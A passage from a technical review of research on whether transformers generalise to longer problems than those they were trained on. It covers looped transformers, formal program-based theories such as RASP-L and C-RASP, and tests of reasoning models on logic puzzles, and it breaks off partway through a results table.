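Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that success depends on what they call simplicity mass, the share of training examples that start within some small, fixed number of steps of the end. Call this share c, and let n be the length of the chains. If c is above zero, then after a training time of at most order

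n² / (cε²),

each step the model takes is a correct step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point. Halving the share of simple examples doubles this bound. If all the examples start far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes unless training time grows exponentially with n.

The reason is that when an untrained model wanders on a long route, its reward barely depends on which steps were good. Suppose that at each step the model has a 50% chance of moving forward and a 50% chance of jumping somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts one step from the correct end, it finishes there 75% of the time, so moving forward clearly raises its expected reward. If it starts 11 steps away, it finishes there 50.02% of the time, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. In the theory, the model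 treats all locations alike, so once it has learned to step forward near the end, it can do so anywhere on the chain.

The proof uses a simplified training set-up. It assumes that the model is already slightly more likely to step forward than back, and that training examples that are not simple start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The experiments worked without the simplified set-up, starting from small random weights.

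Other work also finds that models need easy examples, but that these are not always enough. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a small model rewarded for correct final answers quickly learned 5-step problems, but made almost no progress when trained only on much longer ones. When the training set mixed 5-step and 35-step problems, the reward on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout. According to the paper's theory, training needs a smooth range of difficulty, so that each level prepares the model for the next.

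Models that answer directly behave similarly. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected in graphs where the shortest route between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps. Training on graphs within that limit teaches the model the general method, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

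Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested released language models on lists of equations such as "x₅ = x₇ + x₁₄ + 1", where each variable is 0 or 1 and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 2. Every problem had 15 variables, but the depth varied. When tested at depth 14, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.2% after training only on problems of that depth, about what guessing would give. It scored 99.3% after training on depths 1 to 14, and 98.6% after training only on depths 1 to 9.

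The benefit does not come simply from more varied training data. Training on depths 5, 10 and 15 gave 97% accuracy at depth 15, compared with 53% for training on depths 13, 14 and 15.

Training examples can also be too simple. In an earlier version of the equation experiment, which used whole numbers, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81% on 14-step problems after training on problems of 1 to 9 steps, but 1% after training on problems of 1 to 4 steps. In the second case, only 7% of its answers had the required format, so faulty reasoning may not have been the only problem.

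### What could explain the opposite results

The model failed on longer map routes whether it was trained with supervised or reinforcement learning, so the choice between them does not explain the failure. A shortage of simple examples does not explain it either, because the model had mastered the training routes, which averaged about 13 steps and never exceeded 20.

A more likely explanation is that the two tasks require different decisions at each step. On a chain, only one link leads out of each location, so the model repeats the same local operation however far away the end is, much as in the step formats that worked for parity and addition. On a map, up to four moves are possible, and choosing the right one requires a judgement about the whole remaining route to a destination that may be further away than any in training.

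The models also get their information in different ways. The chain model has every link in its prompt and writes the name of each location it reaches, so it can find the next link by matching names. The map model has to recall the links from its weights, and because it writes only compass directions, it has to work out its current location from all the moves so far. It seems to do this fairly well, since impossible moves were only 6% of its errors on the longest routes. But some of the routes that never reached the destination may have failed because the model tracked its location wrongly.

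The chain model's lack of positional encoding may also have helped, as it did in the copying experiments. However, Llama uses rotary encoding, like the map model, and still solved equations deeper than those in its reinforcement learning data. Those equations also branch, so the model has to work out which ones it needs. In both the chain and equation tasks, the prompt states every link and the solution names each intermediate result, so these are the likelier reasons for the difference. Llama's much broader pretraining may also explain its success, since it had probably seen long calculations before.

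## Looped transformers: running the same layers more times

The models that solved longer chains and equations wrote down each intermediate result, which gave them extra passes through their layers. A looped transformer applies the same stack of layers repeatedly, so it gets extra passes even when it answers directly. A longer problem can get more passes without adding parameters, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits how long a chain the model can follow.

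Let e stand for the token vectors of the problem, B for the stack of layers, and h for the model's internal state, which has one vector per token. The simplest loop starts with h = e and repeats

h ← B(h).

Here the problem enters only once, so anything a later pass needs has to survive all the earlier ones. Many designs therefore re-inject the input, which means adding the problem's vectors back in before every pass:

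h ← B(h + e).

The state then only has to hold the working results, because the problem itself is available again each time.

Repeating layers also helps a model combine facts stored in its weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer does the first look-up in its early layers and the second in later ones, so a fact stored only in the early layers can't be used in the second look-up. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with made-up facts, some of which never appeared in a two-step question during training. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed completely on questions that combined two such facts. A model that ran the same four layers repeatedly learned to answer them, but only after thousands of passes over the training data.

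But looping doesn't guarantee that a model can handle deeper problems than it saw in training. The deduction model that applied one layer eight times improved only within its trained depth.

### How many passes to train with

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) matched the number of passes through the same layers to the problem's length. Their models made n passes to find the parity of n bits or to copy n symbols, and n + 1 passes to add two n-digit binary numbers. For parity, each pass could shift the input one place and update the running parity with the bit that arrives.

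The training data gave the number of passes but no intermediate results. The model can still learn a repeatable step, because the same layers have to give the right answer after five passes for five bits and after six passes for six bits. The models re-injected the input and had no positional encoding. At test time, the number of passes followed the same rule, or the output came from the pass at which the model was most confident. Fan and colleagues report that these models generalised to longer problems better than the alternatives they tested.

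Someone has to know the right number of passes for each training problem, which is easy for parity but not when a problem's difficulty is unclear. Kohli and colleagues therefore chose a random number of passes between two and eight for each batch of examples, regardless of the examples' depth. They also left out re-injection. With more passes at test time, their models answered questions that needed more steps than any in training. But too many passes turned right answers into wrong ones, a problem known as overthinking.

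### Two ways to carry a running result

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained models of both designs and examined how they worked. In the main task, the correct answer to an input such as "Ann, mother, boss, neighbour" would be the neighbour of the boss of Ann's mother. The model has to recall the individual facts from training. Each extra relation adds one condition, one step and one token, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

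The models had three layers and learned from final answers alone. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens (a starting name and up to 11 relations). The table shows accuracy on 64 test chains at each length.

| Input length | Passes matched to length, input re-injected | Random number of passes, no re-injection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 100% | 97% |
| 20 tokens | 70% | 41% |
| 30 tokens | 2% | 3% |

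At a threshold of 70%, the first design has an extrapolation factor of about 1.7. The figures for the second are generous because the researchers chose the best number of passes for each length after seeing the results. The designs also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters.

In the first design, the running result stays at the token where the model gives its answer. On each pass, this token attends to the next relation and updates the result, from Ann to her mother, then to her mother's boss. To check this, Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer token with one from another example. At the fourteenth relation, beyond the training range, the model applied the original example's next relation to the person from the other example in 95% of cases.

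The model can tell which relations it has already used because a relation's vector changes after use. On 20-token inputs, the step that uses the fourteenth relation was normally right 93.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced that relation's vectors with their values from two passes after its use, the model tended to skip the relation, and accuracy fell to 9.4%.

They then corrected the replaced vectors by adding the typical difference between a relation that is ready for use and one the model has already used. They had measured this difference only on relations 5 to 11. Accuracy returned to 93.8%, while a random correction of the same size left it at 9.4%. The model's way of marking its progress therefore carries over to positions absent from training.

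The second design passes the running result along the sequence. The token for the first relation holds Ann's mother, the next token holds the mother's boss, and so on, with the result advancing one or two tokens per pass. When the researchers replaced the vector at the fifth of 14 relations with one from a chain with a different starting name, the final answer matched the other chain's answer in 73% of cases and the original chain's in 12.5%.

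Results in this design also become harder to use after more passes. Five passes after a result first appeared, the researchers could still read the right name from its vector 97% of the time, but it was of little use at the next token. The highest average probability of the correct next name fell from 0.65 to 0.04, and a fixed correction brought it back to 0.70. In both designs, then, the right information has to be present in a form that the next pass can use.

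### Why both designs fail on much longer inputs

In the first design, a longer input damages the running result well before the model reaches the extra relations. Liang and colleagues compared 20-token inputs with 30-token inputs that began with the same 20 tokens. Steps 12 to 19 were identical in both, but the model got 84% of them right in the short inputs and 5.5% in the long ones. When they copied the answer token's vector from the short input to the long input just before each step, accuracy on those steps in the long inputs rose to 83.6%.

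Only the answer token can attend to the extra relations, because the tokens before those relations can attend only to what comes earlier. Attention dilution could be part of the cause, but the experiment does not establish this. The marker of progress also fades, with the difference between used and unused relations only a third as large at the twenty-third relation as at the eleventh.

In the second design, the results themselves become less reliable further along the chain. On inputs with 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct name fell from 0.98 at the fifth relation to 0.71 at the sixteenth.

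Models rarely recover from an error. Among 64 further runs of the first design on 20-token inputs, 21 made an error early enough for the researchers to check whether they recovered. Two of these returned to a correct name, but neither stayed correct. On 30-token inputs, all 64 runs went wrong and none recovered permanently.

If h₁ is the chance of an error at the first step, and each later h the chance of an error at that step when all earlier ones were right, the chance of a flawless chain of K steps is

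(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

If the error rate were constant, accuracy would follow the earlier formula p^t, and 70% at 20 tokens would imply about 58% at 30. The model scored 2%, so the error rate must rise steeply as inputs get longer.

### Right answers without the intended steps

A looped model can also succeed on longer problems without following every step. In another task that Liang and colleagues used, each step multiplies a running number by the next number in the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. A running number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s was, so the earlier steps don't affect the answer.

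If the modulus is prime, only multiplying by zero erases information in this way. The first design generalised to longer inputs with all five non-prime moduli tested but only one of the three primes. The second did so with four of the five non-primes and none of the primes.

With a modulus of 50, the first design gave right answers on longer inputs, but the correct running number was hard to read from its vectors until the last few steps. This does not prove that the model skipped the earlier numbers, because it may have stored them in a form that the method could not detect. But success on a task with such shortcuts is weak evidence that a model can carry out a longer chain. The task with names and relations has no such shortcut, because no relation leads from two different names to the same name. The first design's intermediate results were almost always readable on that task.

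### When extra passes do harm

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how many passes help and when more do harm in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. Their model, a single attention layer without softmax, gets the links of a graph and has to decide whether a route connects each pair of points.

The calculation resembles a random walk. The input P gives the chance that a walker moves from one point to another in one step, with some chance of staying put. Each pass triples the number of steps, so t passes correspond to a walk of 3^t steps. A walker can't reach a point that has no route from the start, so in principle extra passes should be harmless.

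Training, however, produces a slightly different calculation. After t passes, the state of an ideally trained model is

g · P^(3^t) + (1 − g) · E, with g = γ^((3^t − 1)/2).

E treats every point as equally likely, including unconnected ones, and γ is learned in training. After the number of passes used in training, the walkers usually haven't quite spread evenly over the points they can reach. Mixing in a little of E reduces the remaining error, so training sets γ just below 1. This does little harm at first, but g shrinks quickly as passes are added, and eventually unconnected points look connected.

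Yang and colleagues trained a model with three passes on graphs made of eight separate paths of four points, then tested it on graphs made of two paths of 16 points. The longest route grew from 3 links to 15, but the total number of links rose only from 24 to 30 and the number of points stayed at 32, so the main change was in depth. With six passes, the model classified every pair of points correctly. It missed connections when it ran too few passes and reported false ones when it ran too many. According to the formula, the share of E in this example is about 0.02% after three passes, 0.6% after six, 40% after ten and 78% after eleven.

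With the cut-off that the researchers used for calling two points connected, an ideally trained model is certain to be right if the number of passes T satisfies

log₃(ln(3s) / (−ln ρ)) < T < log₃(1 + (3^K − 1) · ln(1 + N/s) / ln(1 + δ/κ)).

Here s is the number of points in the largest connected part of the test graph, N is the total number of points, and ρ measures how slowly a walk spreads out on that graph. K is the number of passes in training, δ is the error left after those passes, and κ is one less than the average number of separate parts in the training graphs. For the two 16-point paths, the formula guarantees success with 6 to 10 passes.

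The lower limit, which the paper calls the graph's hardness, depends only on the test graph. The upper limit also depends on training and rises with K, because more training passes leave less error to compensate for. If K matches the hardness of the training graphs, the theory guarantees success on paths up to almost the square of the training length. One more training pass raises the guaranteed length to almost the fourth power. These results apply in the limit of long paths, with the same number of points in training and testing.

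Models can also be harder to train with more passes. From one starting value of γ, and with the same amount of computation, models trained with up to four passes reached the best solution, while those trained with six or eight hardly improved. Starting γ closer to 1 largely solved this problem.

The proof assumes ideal training and does not cover softmax attention. But extra passes also lowered accuracy in the more conventional models that Liang and colleagues studied. On inputs with 19 relations, the second design's accuracy fell from 41% with 15 passes to 23% with 30.

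### Two ways to keep a loop stable

Extra passes are harmless if the model settles on a fixed point, an answer that further passes leave unchanged. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved that without re-injection the fixed points are almost always isolated states that the weights determine in advance. The problem can then only affect which one the model settles on. With re-injection, the fixed point can vary with the problem.

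Labovich trained single-layer models to give the parity after each bit of a 32-bit string, using up to 30 passes, and tested them on 512 bits with 500 passes. Without re-injection, every version scored 0% on the long strings, though some did well on 32 bits. With re-injection, the best version got every parity right in 99.9% of the long strings, averaged over ten runs. The extrapolation factor is at least 16, with more conditions, more depth and more tokens. But the same version averaged only 29% when trained at a higher learning rate. The models attended only to a window of five tokens, because rotary encoding without that restriction failed on longer strings.

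Rescaling the state after each pass also helped, raising the best score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 21% to 35%, though these puzzles are the same size as the easy ones used in training.

These results are consistent with the limited success of Liang and colleagues' second design, which had no re-injection. That model did not need to settle, because the researchers chose when to read its answer.

On some tasks, a looped model should not settle. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained looped models on Rule 30, a procedure that repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, and small errors spread quickly. The model makes one pass per update, so every pass has to change the row. Training covered up to 12 updates, and the longer tests increased only the number of updates, and therefore passes.

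| Design | Updates completed with at least 95% of rows fully correct | Rows fully correct after 60 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 18 to 31, depending on the run | 0% |
| Plain loop with re-injection | 19 to 25 | 0% |
| Loop with a fixed decay of 0.9 | at least 60 | 99.6% |
| Loop with gated memory | at least 60 | 99.7% |

A plain loop adds each pass's changes to the old state, so errors in that state persist. With a fixed decay, the model multiplies the old state by 0.9 before adding each pass's changes. This halved a small error within six passes, compared with at least 32 in loops without decay. Gated memory gives the model a separate store, with learned gates that control what it writes, keeps and reads. The idea comes from the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

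Fixed decay worked as well as gated memory here, so extending the computation did not require gates. Gates did help in another test, where the model with gated memory recalled 68% of earlier rows without error, compared with 54% for both the plain loop and the loop with a decay of 0.9. However, combining a gate on the main state with a fixed decay worked for 60 updates in only two of five runs.

Re-injecting the input made little difference on Rule 30, probably because the starting row is no longer needed after the first update. In the parity and relation tasks, later passes still need parts of the original input. The best way to stabilise a loop therefore depends on whether the model has to reach a stable answer, keep using the input or keep updating its state.

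### Larger looped models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. The Rule 30 models had fewer than 100,000 parameters, and Labovich's had about a million. Researchers have also built much larger looped language models. According to Labovich, the one that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2025 stopped improving beyond the number of passes used in training.

That result concerns additional passes, not larger problems. A clear test of length generalisation would require a large looped model and training data with a known limit on problem size. Kavuncu and Hafez also trained their gated model on ordinary text, where it was competitive with another looped design, but they measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could solve larger problems.

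## Predicting which tasks extrapolate: formal theories and their tests

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model to find out whether it would generalise. Several theories try to predict the outcome from the task alone. One influential theory began as a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if the task can be solved at every length by a short program that uses only operations a transformer can easily perform.

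### Programs without loops

The programs are written in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language RASP. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can change every token separately, combine two sequences token by token, or compare each token with the earlier ones and average the values of those that match, as attention does. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also limits numbers to small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

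The conjecture applies to models trained until they are nearly perfect within the training range. Such a model is likely to generalise if the task meets three requirements:

1. A single transformer can represent the correct rule for the next token at every input length.
2. A simple RASP-L program expresses that rule.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

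The third requirement rules out shortcuts. The underlying idea is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues offer this idea as a way to predict results and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

### Why counting passes and parity fails

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and writes 2 3 4 5. This procedure gives the next token:

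```
Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
If the last token is ">", write a.
If the last token equals b, stop.
Otherwise, write the last token plus 1.
```

Nothing in it depends on how far apart a and b are. Models whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to 150, the longest length tested, so the extrapolation factor is at least 2.5. Every problem states just two numbers, so only the written answer got longer. The training data also covered the numbers and positions the test needed, which removed two common causes of failure. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, as the third requirement predicts.

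Parity fails because RASP-L has no loops for updating a running result bit by bit, and counting the ones instead can produce totals that exceed its small integers. In the experiments, accuracy was no better than chance on strings at least five tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues tested three other tasks with short programs: sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Models generalised on all three but failed on addition and on copying strings with repeated symbols, two tasks for which the researchers had found no simple program.

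The conjecture also predicted the effects of changing a task's format. With labelled digits, addition has a short program if the model writes the answer backwards and a much longer one if it writes the answer forwards. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most models trained on more than 40 digits succeeded when writing the answer backwards, but none generalised when writing it forwards. Models did generalise with forward answers when the researchers made long carries common in the training data. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, models became less accurate when they used a chain of thought that seems natural to people but has no short program.

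The second requirement is the weak point. For the hard tasks, "no simple program" meant only that the researchers could not write one. RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task lies outside it.

### C-RASP: programs that count earlier positions

A later language, C-RASP, has the exact definition that RASP-L lacks. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, built it around one operation: for each position, count how many positions so far have some property. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". For example, this program checks whether at least half the bits in a string are 1:

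```
ones(i) = number of 1s up to position i;  zeros(i) = number of 0s up to position i
majority(i) = zeros(i) ≤ ones(i)
```

The answer is the value at the last position. For 0 1 1 0 1, the final counts are three 1s and two 0s, so the answer is yes. A transformer can do the same by attending equally to every token so far. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program can be converted into a softmax transformer that works at any length.

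*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* connects C-RASP to learning through an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer Tₙ that is correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens and has nearly the lowest possible complexity score. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some length N₀, Tₙ is also correct on every input of up to n tokens. This is because the complexity score limits the learner to finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so beyond a certain length only correct ones remain. The theorem does not give the size of N₀.

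The paper also proves that some tasks have no C-RASP program, including parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers. Copying has none because too little information can pass from the first half of the text to the second. A fixed program passes on a fixed number of counts. If the first half has N tokens, each count is at most N, so together the counts take about C log N bits for some constant C. Copying an arbitrary string requires information about all N tokens.

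These results also hold for a version of C-RASP that can use some positional information, such as which token came just before. In tests on 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), 13 had a program in this version and four provably did not. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 languages with a program, but failed to do so for the other four. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly by accuracy on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the longest strings were a fully independent test.

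Transformers can generalise to longer inputs on one task but not on a very similar one. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an algorithm that decides whether a given language of this simple kind has a C-RASP program. One of their examples compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb, and transformers generalise on only one of the two.

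The two languages differ in how the number of a's minus the number of b's can change. In the first, whenever this number falls to −1, it must go on to −2 exactly once before returning to zero. A program can check this by counting how often a b brings the number to −1 and how often a b brings it to −2. In the second, the number may rise to 1 and fall back, or rise to 2 first. Because earlier ab blocks can mask an extra rise to 2, the same counts no longer reveal the error.

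C-RASP does not cover everything that transformers can learn. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that C-RASP programs can make only linear comparisons between counts. But transformers scored 94% to 97% in a generalisation test after being trained to check whether the number of a's, raised to a fixed power between 2 and 5, is at least the number of b's.

### How long the training examples must be

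A guarantee that holds only above some unknown training length is of little practical use. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates of that length, for restricted transformers with one or two layers. In their analysis, a model generalises once its behaviour on short training sequences can reproduce all of its internal behaviour on longer ones.

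For more general transformers, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no such estimate is possible. They consider all C-RASP programs up to some size c. Two different programs may agree on every short string and first differ on a long one. The length complexity f(c) is the greatest length at which this can happen:

f(c) = max over P ≠ P′ of size at most c of min { |w| : P(w) ≠ P′(w) }.

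A learner that has seen the right answer for every string up to length f(c) can rule out every wrong program of size c or less. If it has seen only shorter strings, two programs may fit the data equally well.

The negative result is that no computable function is an upper bound on f, even for programs with only two levels of counting. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers, if they round numbers everywhere except inside attention. The proof turns equations into programs. To express 3 × 2 = 6, for instance, a program can accept the string

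```
xxx  zzzy  ZZZY  zzzy  ZZZY
```

in which there are three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that let the program use counts to check that every block is as long as the run of x's. In this way, one can write a program for any equation in whole numbers that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If f had a computable upper bound, a computer could settle any such equation by testing every string up to that length. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do this.

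The result describes the worst case among all programs of a given size, and many tasks are far easier. According to earlier work that the paper cites, a learner restricted to one-level programs can identify majority from strings whose length is at most quadratic in the largest constant the programs use.

Yang and colleagues also proved a positive result for transformers that round numbers inside attention as well. These can count only up to a fixed threshold, so they cannot compute majority at every length. With p bits of precision, d entries per vector and L layers, their length complexity is exponential in a polynomial of p, d and L. A bound this large is unavoidable. A program that checks whether a string has at least 2^p a's is short because writing 2^p in binary takes about p digits. But only strings of at least 2^p symbols, over a million for p = 20, can distinguish it from a program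 that always answers no.

### When a few long examples beat many short ones

These bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to the required length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, from October 2026, considers a random sample of N strings of length up to K, again for transformers that round everywhere. With high probability, the error rate on strings of any length from K upwards is at most

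ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

Here s is the number of different symbols, ρ = s/(s − 1), and B grows with the size of the model and the complexity of the task. C is a length such that any two different transformers of the given sizes give different outputs on some string no longer than C. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s.

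The formula reflects the fact that these models can only add to what they have registered about a string, so their state can change at most about C times. A training string is fully informative once all the changes have happened, and each new symbol triggers the next change with probability at least 1/s. The factor a(K) is therefore a lower bound on the share of training strings that are fully informative.

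Suppose C is 10 and there are two symbols. With strings of length 10, a(K) is 1/1,024. With strings of length 20, it is 0.59, so the bound requires about 600 times fewer strings and 300 times fewer tokens in total. Increasing the length to 40 raises a(K) only to almost 1, so beyond length 20 it is better to add more strings. For strings shorter than 10, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many strings there are.

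The researchers tested this with ordinary training on tasks such as deciding whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, using test strings five times as long as those in training. As predicted, far fewer training strings were needed when the strings were longer. More complex tasks needed more and longer examples, while the size of the trained model mattered relatively little. The theory predicts trends, but its constants are too large to give usable numbers.

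### How the theorems differ from ordinary training

None of these theorems describes gradient descent. The learner in the formal framework is given every input up to length n/2 and minimises a complexity score that ordinary training does not use. The framework's transformers also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts attention dilution. The learner behind the length-complexity bounds can try every program. The October result is closer to ordinary training because it uses a limited sample, but one of its two learners draws random weights until some fit the data perfectly, and the other may pick any weights that fit. The result also assumes random strings and transformers without positional encoding.

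Fitting the training data better can make extrapolation worse. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested models throughout training on texts longer than those they had trained on. With weight decay, which is standard, results peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, they peaked at 44,000 steps, but by the end of training recall on a long-text benchmark had fallen to almost half its maximum. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem. These tests lengthened the text but did not separately vary the depth of reasoning.

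### Seven theories and one set of tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories in October 2026. They worked out what each theory predicts for every task, proving new results where the literature had none, and checked the predictions with their tests from size 32 up to 256. They tested 27 designs on each task, each combining a model size with a positional encoding. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 135 runs stayed above the 90% threshold throughout. The table compares the predictions with the outcomes. Some theories set limits on what any transformer can do, so for them "easy" means only "not ruled out".

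| Theory | How it models a transformer or a task | "Easy" predictions correct | "Hard" predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks one earlier token | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a sum with a threshold | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| C-RASP | Counts of earlier positions | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
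| MPC | Many small computers exchanging messages in a few rounds | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from earlier to later text | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | A task is hard if changing almost any one bit changes the answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

C-RASP did best, predicting 13 of 16 outcomes correctly. Sensitivity applies to only six of these tasks and predicted five of them correctly. Ten of the 16 tasks were hard, so a rule that always predicted "hard" would have matched Star-free and beaten AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO.

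Overall, 79% of the "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 49% of the "easy" ones. Part of this gap reflects the number of hard tasks. But a gap is also to be expected because an "easy" prediction is often based on a hand-built solution, or on the lack of any proof that the task is impossible, and neither means that training will find a solution.

### Results by task and positional encoding

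| Task | Did any model generalise from 32 to 256? |
|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? Is any bit 1? | Yes |
| Majority | Yes |
| The "all", "any" and parity questions about two fixed, hidden positions | Yes, with some encodings |
| Which symbol is at a stated position among the first 20? | Yes, with sinusoidal encoding |
| One-hop retrieval | Yes, in 5 of 27 designs, with relative encodings |
| One kind of bracket, nested to any depth | Yes, in 1 of 135 runs, with no encoding and a start marker |
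| Brackets nested to a limited depth | No |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested to any depth | No |
| Parity of all the bits | No |
| Adding two binary numbers | No |
| Two-hop and three-hop retrieval | No |
| Does a list of links contain a given link? | No, unless training labelled every link |
| Does a route connect two points? | No |

These tasks differ in what a longer input adds. In the majority task, every added bit is a condition that can affect the answer. In the tasks with hidden or stated positions, those positions stay among the first 20, so longer inputs add only distractors. The researchers left the stated-position task out of the comparison with the theories because limiting the positions makes it a different problem.

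None of the theories explains why a particular encoding suits a particular task. The bracket results were especially unexpected. Every applicable theory predicted that brackets with limited nesting would be easy, but models learned them only within the training range. One model did generalise on unlimited nesting of a single kind of bracket, for which Yang and Chiang had written a simple counting program.

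### Where majority and retrieval contradict the theories

Majority is a counterexample to Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO. In the first two, each attention head selects a single token, so a fixed number of heads cannot count the 1s in strings of arbitrary length. BAPO allows only a fixed amount of information to pass from the first part of a string to the rest, but the number of 1s among n bits takes about log n bits to write down. Real attention averages over all the tokens, which makes majority easy.

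Retrieval poses the opposite problem, because trained transformers generalised on a task that C-RASP cannot express. In one-hop retrieval, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that follows it. For b d a b c a, the last symbol is a, the previous a is third, and the answer is b. A second hop starts from that b, finds the b at the beginning and returns d. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP has no program for even one hop, because it spreads attention evenly and cannot look up the latest match for a given symbol.

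This is weaker evidence against C-RASP than it might seem, because the theory requires a program to work on every string and the test used random strings. With four symbols and no immediate repeats, the chance that the previous match is more than 32 tokens back is (2/3)³¹, or about three in a million. Longer strings therefore add distractors but almost never require the model to look further back.

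With two or three hops, the models did not generalise. This agrees with C-RASP but contradicts Star-free, AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO, all of which predict that any fixed number of hops is easy. Even when training and test problems were the same size, the models solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three.

A theory can also correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP theories classify parity as hard because their formal models cannot compute it. But in a separate experiment on 8-bit strings, where a solution certainly exists, training accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%, so the difficulty there was in learning. Sensitivity comes closer to explaining this. Flipping any one of n bits changes the parity, while in a random string, on average only about √n of the bits would change the majority if flipped individually. According to the sensitivity theory,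 solutions to highly sensitive tasks occupy such small regions of weight space that training is unlikely to reach them.

Learning was also the obstacle when models had to find a given link in a list. They failed when training labelled only the final answer, but one design generalised to 256 links when the question came first and training marked whether each link matched it.

All seven theories describe a single pass through the layers, with no written steps. The researchers also tested five released language models, including GPT-5, without reasoning. At 128 items, the models reliably solved only two kinds of task: checking whether all or any of the bits are 1, and finding a link in a list. They failed on the majority task, which small transformers had learned. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it solved most of the tasks at 128 items.

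## Logic puzzles with more people and more clues: reasoning models at growing size

Unlike the models in the formal theories, reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Researchers often test them on logic puzzles, because software can generate a puzzle of any size and check the solution. For most of these models, nobody outside the developer knows which puzzle sizes occurred in training. In one experiment with an open model, the researchers avoided part of this problem by doing the last stage of training themselves.

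### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In a two-person example from *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her statement is then true, so Oliver is a knave. But then "Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave" are both false, which makes Oliver's "if and only if" statement true, and a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is false, so Oliver is a knight, and his statement is true, as a knight's must be.

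Each extra person adds a statement and doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 128 with seven and 256 with eight. Larger puzzles therefore have more conditions and more tokens, and usually take more steps to solve.

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with 3 to 7 people, all sizes mixed together. The model received the full reward only if it identified every person correctly and kept its reasoning separate from its answer. Over the first 1,000 training steps, its average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. The table shows accuracy in percent.

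| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
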